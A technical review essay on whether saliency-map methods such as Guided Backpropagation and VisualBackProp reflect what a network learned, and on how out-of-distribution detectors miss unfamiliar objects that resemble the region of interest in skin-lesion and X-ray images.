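Guided Backpropagation drops the units with weight −1, and the filters of the remaining units sum to twice the original patch. For the patch (0, 1), it gives (0, 2). Every active filter points roughly towards the patch, so the filters add up to a copy of it unless negative terms cancel them. Each convolutional filter covers only a small patch, so the copies appear in the right places and form a picture. Nie and colleagues identify the backward ReLU and the local connections as the two causes of this effect.

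The plain gradient also has this problem to some extent. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions, and found that its gradient map marks edges. Suppose the filter is (−1, 2) and slides along a strip of pixels with the values 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1. The filter's output is positive everywhere except where the brightness drops, where it is −5 + 2 = −3 and the ReLU outputs zero. Apart from the two ends of the strip, the gradient is (1, 1, 2, −1, 1, 1). It is constant over the flat parts and jumps at the edge, even though the filter is arbitrary and untrained.

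A detector that uses edge-like maps could separate a Californian road from an indoor track because their edges differ. A detector that used an ordinary edge filter and no neural network could do the same. A high detection rate on two very different datasets is therefore not evidence that the maps reflect what the steering network learned.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can determine the result of a sanity check. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network might reasonably do the same. In that case, similar maps would not be evidence for or against the method.

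They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, for example of an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. After training on such pairs, the network's Guided Backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso. Maps from a random network and from one not yet trained on the pairs covered both objects. So Guided Backpropagation can depend on the model. The evidence is example pictures without measurements, but it fits with the theory of Nie and colleagues, since a method can copy edges from the image while the network affects which edges it copies.

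In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) also built a task with a known answer, placing every bird in the training images against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it was right on 97% of test pictures containing only sky or bamboo. Nearly all the saliency methods, including Guided Backpropagation, put much of their emphasis on the background. This is encouraging, but the highest similarity scores (0.78 to 0.98) came from comparing each map with a map of the background alone, and a method that drew every edge in the picture would probably do well on that comparison too.

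Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a disagreement between two kinds of test. They replaced the patches that a map rated most important with blurred copies, one by one, and measured how far the network's score fell. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation found more influential patches than the plain gradient did, even though it does much worse on the randomisation test.

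One of their explanations concerns SSIM. If two patches are unrelated, their covariance is about zero, and only the constant $c_2$ remains in the numerator of SSIM's second factor:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}\le\frac{c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

With both variances at 400 and $c_2$ = 58.5, a common choice for 8-bit images, this is at most 0.07. A saliency method that returned new random noise every time would therefore seem extremely sensitive to the weights. Plain gradients in deep ReLU networks are themselves noisy, which may partly explain their good result.

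The other explanation is that the lower layers still shape the map when only the top layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of a VGG-16 network, randomised everything above them, and made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. Faces, hats and the outline of a fish still stood out, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed dark. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake, the layers above can't recover it.

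Strong features also tend to stay important after weights are randomised. Suppose two equally large groups of features feed into a unit with random weights, and those in the first group are ten times as strong. When the first group's total is positive, the second group's total exceeds it only about 3% of the time. A faithful map should therefore still somewhat resemble the original, so a method whose maps change more isn't necessarily better. Networks with skip connections, which pass a layer's input on unchanged, stay even closer to the original. In a ResNet-34, randomising one layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals.

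Neither group of critics disputes that a map that explains a model should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a yes-or-no check and stop using it to rank methods. Later work mostly takes a similar view. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs the test as a complementary check and cites their objections, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient.

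A saliency method can pass the weight-randomisation test and still be unable to detect novel inputs. In a linear model, randomising the weights changes the gradient map completely, so the method passes, but the map is the same for every image.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, set an explicit pass mark for the test. They trained Inception v3 networks to recognise pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in one set of X-rays and pneumonia in another, then randomised the weights from the top layer down. A method passed if the SSIM between its maps before and after full randomisation was lower than the average SSIM between the trained network's maps of two different patients. Randomising the whole network therefore had to change the map more than switching to another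 patient's X-ray did on average.

Each cell gives the SSIM after randomisation, followed by the pass mark. XRAI is a method that scores whole regions using integrated gradients.

| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia | Result in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 / 0.239, failed | 0.173 / 0.200, passed | passed |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 / 0.314, failed | 0.253 / 0.315, passed | changed with the labels |
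| Integrated gradients | 0.306 / 0.239, failed | 0.230 / 0.212, failed | depended on the measure |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.567 / 0.501, failed | 0.324 / 0.600, passed | – |
| XRAI | 0.814 / 0.631, failed | 0.723 / 0.646, failed | not tested |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 / 0.435, passed | 0.369 / 0.542, passed | passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.355 / 0.359, passed | 0.234 / 0.299, passed | failed |
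| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 / 0.627, passed | 0.494 / 0.564, passed | failed |

Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Several of these results could easily have gone the other way. On pneumothorax, the gradient failed by 0.011, while Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation passed by 0.005 and 0.004, margins far smaller than the spread between images. Guided Backpropagation also fell below the pass mark only at the last step, when the bottom layer became random too, so its pass conflicts less with the 2018 result than it appears to in the table. XRAI's failures and SmoothGrad's failure on pneumothorax are clearer.

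The pass marks also measure how alike the maps of familiar images are. Chest X-rays are among the most uniform photographs, with the same organs in roughly the same places, yet the gradient maps of two patients had an average SSIM of only 0.20 to 0.24. Grad-CAM and XRAI maps were more alike, at 0.44 to 0.65, perhaps partly because they are smoother. If familiar maps vary this much, the map of an unfamiliar image has to differ from them a lot to stand out. An autoencoder might still find regularities that a comparison of pairs misses, but road scenes are more varied than X-rays and should be harder.

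Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of network twice and compared the two networks' maps of the same X-ray. XRAI was the most repeatable, with an SSIM of 0.643 on pneumothorax and 0.836 on pneumonia. SmoothGrad was the least repeatable, with 0.176 and 0.270. XRAI's figures fell to 0.487 and 0.754 when the two networks were of different kinds. Networks trained directly to locate the disease gave much more consistent results on pneumothorax, with an SSIM of 0.976.

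Low repeatability isn't necessarily a defect, since two networks can reach equally good diagnoses from different parts of an image. But on pneumothorax, a trained network's SmoothGrad map was more similar to the map of a network with random weights (0.565) than to that of a second trained network (0.176). The same was true of XRAI (0.814 with the random network, 0.643 with the second trained one). The similarity to the random network's maps can't come from anything the trained network learned about collapsed lungs.

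For a detector, this means that an engineer would have to define a normal map from the exact network in use and redefine it after every update. It also suggests another explanation for ThirdEye's good results on faulty steering networks. ThirdEye uses SmoothGrad, and its threshold came from a different, healthy network, so a second healthy network might also have set off alarms because its maps were different. Running ThirdEye on one healthy network with a threshold from another would show whether that is so.

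### Maps from a network that has never seen clothing

Chen and colleagues expected an unfamiliar image to produce a garbled map. The closest controlled test of this is in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, where Adebayo and colleagues gave Fashion MNIST images to four networks. One was trained on Fashion MNIST, and the others on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. The researchers compared the maps from each of the other three networks with those from the Fashion MNIST network, over 190 examples.

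The table gives SSIM followed by rank correlation for five of the 15 methods. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies when one adds noise to the image.

| Method | Trained on digits | Trained on birds and dogs | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.54 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.01 | 0.46 / −0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.00 |
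| VarGrad | 0.92 / 0.37 | 0.93 / 0.25 | 0.87 / 0.03 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.51 | 0.82 / 0.08 | 0.80 / 0.25 |

Many of the maps looked alike and were similar by SSIM, whether or not the network had been trained on clothing. A network trained only on birds and dogs can produce a tidy map of a shirt. For most methods, however, the ranking of pixels by saliency was unrelated between the maps, so a person or program that judges by overall appearance could miss the difference. Some of the similarity may come from the plain backgrounds of these pictures, since SSIM gives matching blank patches a perfect score.

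This result counts against the idea that unfamiliar images give visibly garbled maps, but it doesn't show that a detector would fail. The comparison holds the image fixed and changes the network. A detector uses one network and has to compare its map of a shirt with its usual maps of birds and dogs. The shirt map could be very different from the others even if all of them look tidy. Adebayo and colleagues didn't make that comparison, although it would have needed no new networks.

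### What people went by

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% of them had some experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's label and a saliency map (gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients), and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale.

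In one condition, the dogs belonged to breeds that the network had not been trained on, and every image came with a wrong label. Participants tended not to recommend the network, and their main reason was the wrong labels. The choice of saliency method made no statistically significant difference in this condition. Because a person who knew dogs could spot the wrong labels, we can't tell from this experiment whether anyone could recognise an unfamiliar breed from the map.

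The condition with misleading backgrounds is more informative about the maps. Most participants said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 2, compared with 4 for the normal network. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both networks. But some people still recommended the network with misleading backgrounds, and the group rejected it less firmly than the networks that gave wrong labels. Similarly, if a clinic sent suspicious maps to a doctor, the doctor might notice something odd about a map and still not know whether it matters.

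### Small changes to the image

Adebayo and colleagues cite Ghorbani, Abid and Zou among the researchers who have shown that one can manipulate saliency maps deliberately. As mentioned earlier, one such attack left the network's output unchanged. The small network with two switches shows how this can happen:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

| Input | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
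| (1.01, 1.00) | 2.05 | (5, −1) |
| (1.00, 1.01) | 2.02 | (2, 2) |

Each input value changes by 0.01 and the output by about 1.5%, but the gradient goes from (5, −1) to (2, 2) because the second unit, which was barely active, has switched off. Similarly, a steering network could output almost the same angle while its gradient map changed sharply, and a detector based on the map would then raise a false alarm. A map can also look normal when the prediction is wrong.

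It is unclear how often this would happen on an ordinary drive. The attacks are designed to find the most damaging change, and random camera noise of the same size would usually affect the saliency map much less, just as it affects a network's output less. Someone could use the attack to disrupt a car, for instance by altering its surroundings so that it kept raising alarms and slowing down, although a change that works on pixels may not work once it is printed and photographed.

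Smoother networks may reduce the problem. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced ReLUs and max-pooling with smooth approximations and found that the maps became more reliable on one standard measure. The gradient of a smoothed network changes gradually instead of jumping. SmoothGrad reduces the jumps without changing the network, but it is slow.

### VisualBackProp and recent evaluations

None of these tests covered VisualBackProp, the method used in the driving detectors of Chen and colleagues and of Mohseni and colleagues. Yona and Greenfeld tested only Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient, which they call "vanilla backpropagation" and abbreviate as VBP. Binder and colleagues compared the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation.

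VisualBackProp may do badly on these tests, partly because it ignores the fully connected layers, so randomising them would not change its maps. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2020 that methods which modify the backward pass and add up only positive contributions barely respond to a network's higher layers. That result doesn't apply directly to VisualBackProp, which doesn't backpropagate gradients, but VisualBackProp also lacks negative terms that could cancel positive ones. Random filters in the first layer would still respond to edges in the road, and those edges could appear in the map. Anyone with the original steering network could check this by randomising its convolutional layers and running the whole detector again.

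Recent evaluations suggest that one shouldn't judge by eye whether a saliency map follows the model, because a map that resembles an edge drawing can still depend heavily on the model's weights. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a saliency method whose maps can look like the output of an edge detector. For 100 ImageNet images, the maps produced after randomising the whole network had an average correlation of only 0.278 with the originals. The regions that the two sets of maps selected had an overlap of 0.042, where 1 means identical regions.

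The choice of similarity measure remains a problem because it affects the result. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the same maps appeared more alike before and after randomisation under ordinary correlation than under rank correlation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a newer version of the test that averages results over noisy copies of each image to make the results more stable.

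Most of these studies change the model and keep the image the same. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) adds a test that keeps the network fixed, shuffles the image's pixels and measures how much the saliency map changes. This is closer to detecting unfamiliar inputs, but a shuffled image looks almost nothing like a normal photograph, and the test used only 32 pictures of pets. It would be more useful to put an unfamiliar object into a familiar scene and compare the change in the map with the variation between familiar scenes.

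## Unfamiliar objects that detectors overlook

Anthony and colleagues tested detectors on unfamiliar objects in familiar kinds of images, although they compared the detectors' scores instead of saliency maps. They trained classifiers on images without ink marks or other foreign objects, then ran 40 detectors on new images that contained them. When the objects were small, detectors mostly did better if the object resembled the region of interest, the part of the image that holds what the model was trained to classify. This is surprising because one would expect an object to be easier to detect the less it looks like anything in the training images.

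They call this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after a psychology experiment in which people counted the passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later experiments found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching.

Saliency-based detection assumes that the saliency map leaves out nothing important. The study tests this assumption only indirectly, because none of the 40 detectors compares a new image's saliency map with those of familiar images.

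### Ink, colour charts and squares

Most of the images were photographs of skin lesions from ISIC, a public collection. The researchers sorted them by hand. They used 25,266 photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts to train classifiers to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, and another 6,316 such photographs as familiar test images. The novel images had either ink on the skin or a colour chart. The study also used images of metal nuts and pills with ink on them, and chest X-rays with artificial squares. In all, it included seven benchmarks and 11,355 images annotated by colour.

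An object counted as similar if its average colour was close to that of the region of interest. The lesions had an average RGB colour of (176, 116, 77) and the red charts had (222, 52, 57), so the distance between them is √(46² + 64² + 20²), or 81. For blue charts it is 130. With a cutoff of 90, red, orange and yellow charts counted as similar, while green, blue, black and grey ones did not. Of the ink colours, only red counted as similar.

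Photographs with blue charts might differ from those with red charts in other ways, such as the clinic they came from, so Anthony and colleagues made recoloured copies. Adding (111, 64, 20) to every pixel of an average blue chart gives it the average colour of a lesion but preserves its texture. They gave all the dissimilar charts the lesion colour and turned the similar ones black.

Each classifier was trained 25 times from different random seeds, using three network designs. Of the 40 detectors, 17 were feature-based (using the classifier's internal features) and 13 were confidence-based (here, using its output or last hidden layer). Five required changes to the classifier's training, and five used a separate model. Counting all variants, there were 3,795 settings.

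For each type of object, Anthony and colleagues reported the setting that worked best on that type. These are best-case results, because an engineer wouldn't know in advance which object to expect. The setting also affected how ink colours compared. With the Mahalanobis method, red ink was easier to detect than black or purple at most layers of the network, but not at every layer.

### Darkening the heart

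The X-ray experiment is the most direct test of whether the region of interest causes the effect. The classifiers were used to detect an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright area. Anthony and colleagues added squares of varying brightness at random positions, each covering 1% of the image, and tried to detect them with the Mahalanobis method. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, and the AUROC dropped by an average of 6.31% from the brightest to the darkest.

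They then reduced the brightness of the heart in the training images to a third and trained new classifiers. This reversed the result, making dark squares easier to detect than bright ones. The AUROC dropped by an average of 4.28% from the darkest squares to the brightest.

This result is hard to explain by how unusual the squares were. Darkening the hearts made dark areas more common in the training images and bright ones rarer, so a detector that responds to unusual brightness should have become better at finding bright squares. But the experiment used only one detector, and it changed both the appearance of a large part of every image and what the classifier was trained to detect. Darkening an equally large area unrelated to the diagnosis would show whether the classifier's task matters or only the typical contents of the images.

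### Results on skin images

On the real photographs of ink and colour charts, the average AUROC of the feature-based detectors was 7.1 points lower for dissimilar objects than for similar ones. For the confidence-based detectors, the drop was 1.5 points. Anthony and colleagues conclude that feature-based detectors are more affected, but splitting the averages by benchmark makes this less clear:

| Average drop in AUROC, in points | Ink | Colour charts | Recoloured charts |
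|---|---|---|---|
| 17 feature-based detectors | 12.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 13 confidence-based detectors | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 |

The two groups differ only on ink, and only 22 photographs had red ink alone, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black. With 22 novel images, an AUROC of 77% has a margin of error of more than ten points either way. The published confidence intervals are much narrower because they measure variation between the 25 copies of the classifier, which were all given the same photographs. The 17 detectors also shared these photographs, so their matching results are not independent.

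Choosing the best setting makes this worse, because scores vary more by chance in a small group, and a method with more settings to choose from is more likely to score well by luck. KNN had 330 settings on ResNet-18, while GAIA-A had only one. The abstract's most striking figure, a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black with the Mahalanobis method, depends on the same 22 photographs.

The recoloured charts are better evidence. Recolouring switched the groups: charts that had been blue or green now had the lesion's colour, and those that had been red were now black. All 30 feature-based and confidence-based detectors still did better on the lesion-coloured charts, although the difference should have reversed if it had come from something else in the photographs. Colour does seem to matter, but the effect for these charts is about 4 points.

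The effect is also limited to smaller charts. Detectors found charts covering 10% or more of the image almost perfectly whatever their colour, so the main analysis excludes them.

### The gradient-based detectors

The study includes three detectors based on gradients. GAIA-A uses averages of attribution gradients, and GradNorm uses the size of a parameter gradient. The third, GradOrth, projects the parameter gradient onto directions that matter for familiar images. (The study's reference for GradNorm is to an unrelated method of the same name, but the settings it lists match the detector of Huang and colleagues.)

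The table gives their AUROC on ResNet-18, first for similar objects and then for dissimilar ones, along with two simpler detectors.

| Detector | Ink | Colour charts | Recoloured charts | Pills | Metal nuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA-A | 68.93 / 65.55 | 50.59 / 47.67 | 50.52 / 46.72 | 36.47 / 32.18 | 59.43 / 42.61 |
| GradNorm | 75.63 / 72.43 | 75.11 / 71.37 | 70.84 / 68.89 | 80.13 / 79.07 | 60.34 / 59.83 |
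| GradOrth | 72.80 / 72.74 | 59.80 / 57.02 | 63.72 / 57.06 | 86.86 / 78.59 | 65.45 / 53.00 |
| Highest class probability | 69.83 / 68.74 | 57.45 / 55.37 | 61.72 / 55.27 | 78.46 / 78.33 | 58.75 / 45.34 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.98 / 63.64 | 96.71 / 95.40 | 96.11 / 93.77 | 71.86 / 68.72 | 69.77 / 58.30 |

All three gradient-based detectors did worse on dissimilar objects in every column, though sometimes by a negligible amount, so using gradients evidently doesn't avoid the problem.

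A detector can have a small drop and still perform poorly. On metal nuts, GradNorm lost only half a point, but its AUROC was about 60% for both colours of ink, not far above chance. On colour charts, the Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of 95.40% even for dissimilar objects, 20 points higher than GradNorm's for similar ones. A detector that scored images at random would have no drop, which may partly explain why the better detectors in the study tended to have slightly larger drops.

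GAIA-A has a more basic problem. Anthony and colleagues report AUROCs below 50% in 18 of its 24 results across the three network designs and the four benchmarks with real objects. On a vision transformer, for instance, it scored 34.78% for red ink and 31.19% for the other colours. GAIA's creators observed abnormal gradients with novel images from entirely different datasets, but these gradients don't seem to occur reliably when a small object appears in an otherwise familiar picture.

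GradNorm's score takes a simpler form on the skin images because the classifier has only two classes. If the more likely class has probability $p$, the distance between the prediction and a uniform one is

$$\left|p-\tfrac12\right|+\left|(1-p)-\tfrac12\right|=2p-1$$

This ranks images in the same order as the highest class probability. If GradNorm uses only the last layer, any advantage over that simple detector must come from the other factor, the size of the features. The advantage was between 16 and 18 points on colour charts but less than 6 on ink. (The study also tried GradNorm with gradients from other layers, so the reported figures may not come from the last one.)

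Detectors with these AUROCs would still miss many unfamiliar images in a clinic. At a threshold that accepts 80% of familiar images, GradNorm also accepted 53% of the photographs with red ink and 54% of those with other ink. GAIA-A accepted 55% and 64%, respectively.

The metal nuts are weak evidence about colour. Only eight had black ink and eight had blue, and the two inks were about equally far from the nuts' average colour (45.1 for black and 40.9 for blue). The study separates similar from different colours at a distance of 42, which falls between them. Its table of distances lists blue as the similar colour, but its results captions list black. A large drop on the nuts, such as GAIA-A's 17 points, could easily come from the particular ones tested.

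### Wrong diagnoses on marked skin

Overlooked ink marks matter because the classifier often misdiagnoses the images that contain them. Anthony and colleagues found that ResNet-18 classified 90.8% of familiar images correctly but only 74.3% of novel ones. Accuracy dropped most with purple ink, by far the most common colour. It was 20 points lower with purple and 9 points lower with black.

Anthony and colleagues argue that a detector should flag images containing unfamiliar objects even when the classifier is right, because an object can hide the visual signs needed for a diagnosis, in which case a correct answer may be a coincidence.

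The accuracy figures compare different lesions, and doctors may be more likely to draw on skin around lesions that are hard to diagnose. An earlier experiment by Winkler and colleagues, described in *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), avoided this problem by comparing photographs of the same 130 lesions with and without surgical markings. The classifier misclassified many more benign lesions as malignant when the markings were present. So ink can cause errors by itself, although the experiment didn't separate the effects of different colours.

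The loss of accuracy was only weakly correlated (0.39) with the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method. A detector could therefore often miss ink that causes many errors, even if it is good at finding ink that causes few.

### Why colour might matter

Anthony and colleagues think the cause lies in how feature-based detectors measure distance. They describe a network's features in terms of principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the training images vary along them. The Mahalanobis distance from the average familiar image is then

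$$d^2=\sum_k\frac{z_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $z_k$ is the image's displacement along direction $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of familiar images in that direction. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 1. A displacement of 10 in the first adds 10²/100 = 1 to the total, while a displacement of only 3 in the second adds 9. If the colour of an object mostly moves the features along directions with high variance, even a large change in colour has little effect on the score.

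To test this, the researchers measured how well each direction separated similar from dissimilar ink. Directions with higher variance tended to separate them better, with a rank correlation of 0.47. This supports the first part of the explanation but doesn't explain the whole effect. If a detector were just largely insensitive to colour, it should perform about equally well on red and black ink. For red ink to score higher, it must also change the features in directions where familiar images vary little. It might do so by partly activating the filters for lesions where there is no lesion, but the researchers didn't test this.

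The explanation also applies only to detectors that measure distances in feature space. The highest class probability doesn't use these distances, but it still dropped by 6.45 points on the recoloured charts.

Two detectors that don't depend on the classifier complicate the analogy with attention. Deep SVDD measures how far an image is from the centre of the familiar images in its own network's features, and Foreign Patch Interpolation trains a network to recognise patches from other images. Both had drops similar to those of the other detectors. Anthony and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect isn't just a by-product of the classifier handling some colours well. But it also suggests that the classifier's attention isn't always the cause. Lesions are what varies most in these photographs, so a network trained on the photographs for another purpose might become sensitive to the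 same colours.

One detector had no drop on any of the three skin-image benchmarks. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. The detector adds noise to a photograph, has the model rebuild it, and computes the squared error between the original and the rebuilt version. It may have avoided a drop because this error depends directly on pixel values, and black ink differs from pale skin at least as much as red ink does. But the detector took almost 4.8 seconds per image, compared with about 12 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis method.

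Detection also gets worse when the training images contain misleading correlations, as Regmi (2026) notes in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*. If a hospital left marked images in its training set and most of the malignant lesions had ink beside them, a new image with ink would look familiar. Regmi also says that novel objects closely resembling familiar classes are especially hard to detect. This and the gorilla effect can both be true, although they sound like opposites, because Regmi's point concerns the similarity of a whole object to a known class, while the gorilla effect concerns the colour of a small object that doesn't belong in the picture.

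### Removing colour from the features

The first remedy follows from the explanation. Anthony and colleagues found the five directions that best separated similar from dissimilar objects and removed them from the features:

$$F_\perp=(I-UU^\top)F$$

Here $F$ is the list of features and the columns of $U$ are the five directions. The directions were chosen using colour charts, and the detectors were then tested on ink. With the Mahalanobis method, the AUROC rose from 63.6% to 75.8% for dissimilar ink but hardly changed for red ink (77.0% to 77.5%). FeatureNorm, another feature-based detector, improved from 52.9% to 74.5% on dissimilar ink. The additional computation took about two milliseconds per image.

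This is a large improvement, but the method is sensitive to how many directions it removes. With ten instead of five, the Mahalanobis method's AUROC was 53.7% for red ink and 59.4% for the other colours. Anthony and colleagues compared five and ten directions on the ink images themselves, so the results with five are probably slightly too good. The gap between red and the other colours also narrowed for XOOD-M, another feature-based detector, but only because it got worse on both.

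An engineer needs examples of objects in different colours to find which feature directions to remove. Removing these directions may help the detector find other coloured objects, but there is no reason to expect it to help with an object of unfamiliar shape or texture. If such an object mostly changed the features along the removed directions, the detector would be less able to detect it.

The other remedy was to randomly vary the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. Light variation raised the Mahalanobis method's AUROC for both kinds of ink but left a gap of 14.6 points between them, slightly more than the original 13.3. With KNN, the gap shrank from 15.6 to 12.9 points.

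Even light variation reversed the effect for the gradient-based detectors, making red ink harder to detect. GradNorm fell from 75.63% to 62.81% on red ink but only from 72.43% to 71.27% on the other colours, and GradOrth changed similarly. GAIA-A got worse on both and was close to chance. Stronger variation also lowered the classifier's accuracy on familiar images by 5.5 points.

A detector's weaknesses can depend on how the classifier was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) test 21 detectors on versions of the same network design, ResNet-50, trained in different ways. An engineer who chose a detector for one version would have to test it again after changing the training procedure, even if the architecture and the familiar images stayed the same.

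### What might happen with saliency maps

Anthony and colleagues used saliency maps only to check that their classifiers relied on the lesions. They show maps from seven methods for three photographs, and all the maps highlight the lesion. This is reasonable but limited evidence, because some methods, such as integrated gradients, partly reproduce the image whatever the network has learned. The researchers didn't compare their maps with maps from a network with random weights.

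A detector that compares saliency maps might be even more prone to the gorilla effect, though this is an inference and one could also argue the opposite. Red ink could activate the filters for lesions and appear as a second bright spot in the map, which an autoencoder trained on maps with one spot would probably reconstruct badly. Black ink might activate only the early edge filters, in which case VisualBackProp would remove it and the map would look normal.

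On the other hand, an object that changes a diagnosis must influence the network. Purple ink was associated with a 20-point loss of accuracy, so at least some of these marks probably affected the output, and a faithful map should show their influence. Comparing maps could then reveal ink that the feature-based detectors missed. The study has no equivalent of the mattress in the lane, because ink that leaves the diagnosis unchanged is mostly harmless, while a car that ignores a mattress will hit it.

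The public colour annotations make this fairly easy to test. One could train an autoencoder on the saliency maps of unmarked lesions, then compare its scores for the same photograph with a lesion-coloured chart and with a black one. Repeating this using maps from a network with random weights would show whether any difference came from what the classifier had learned.
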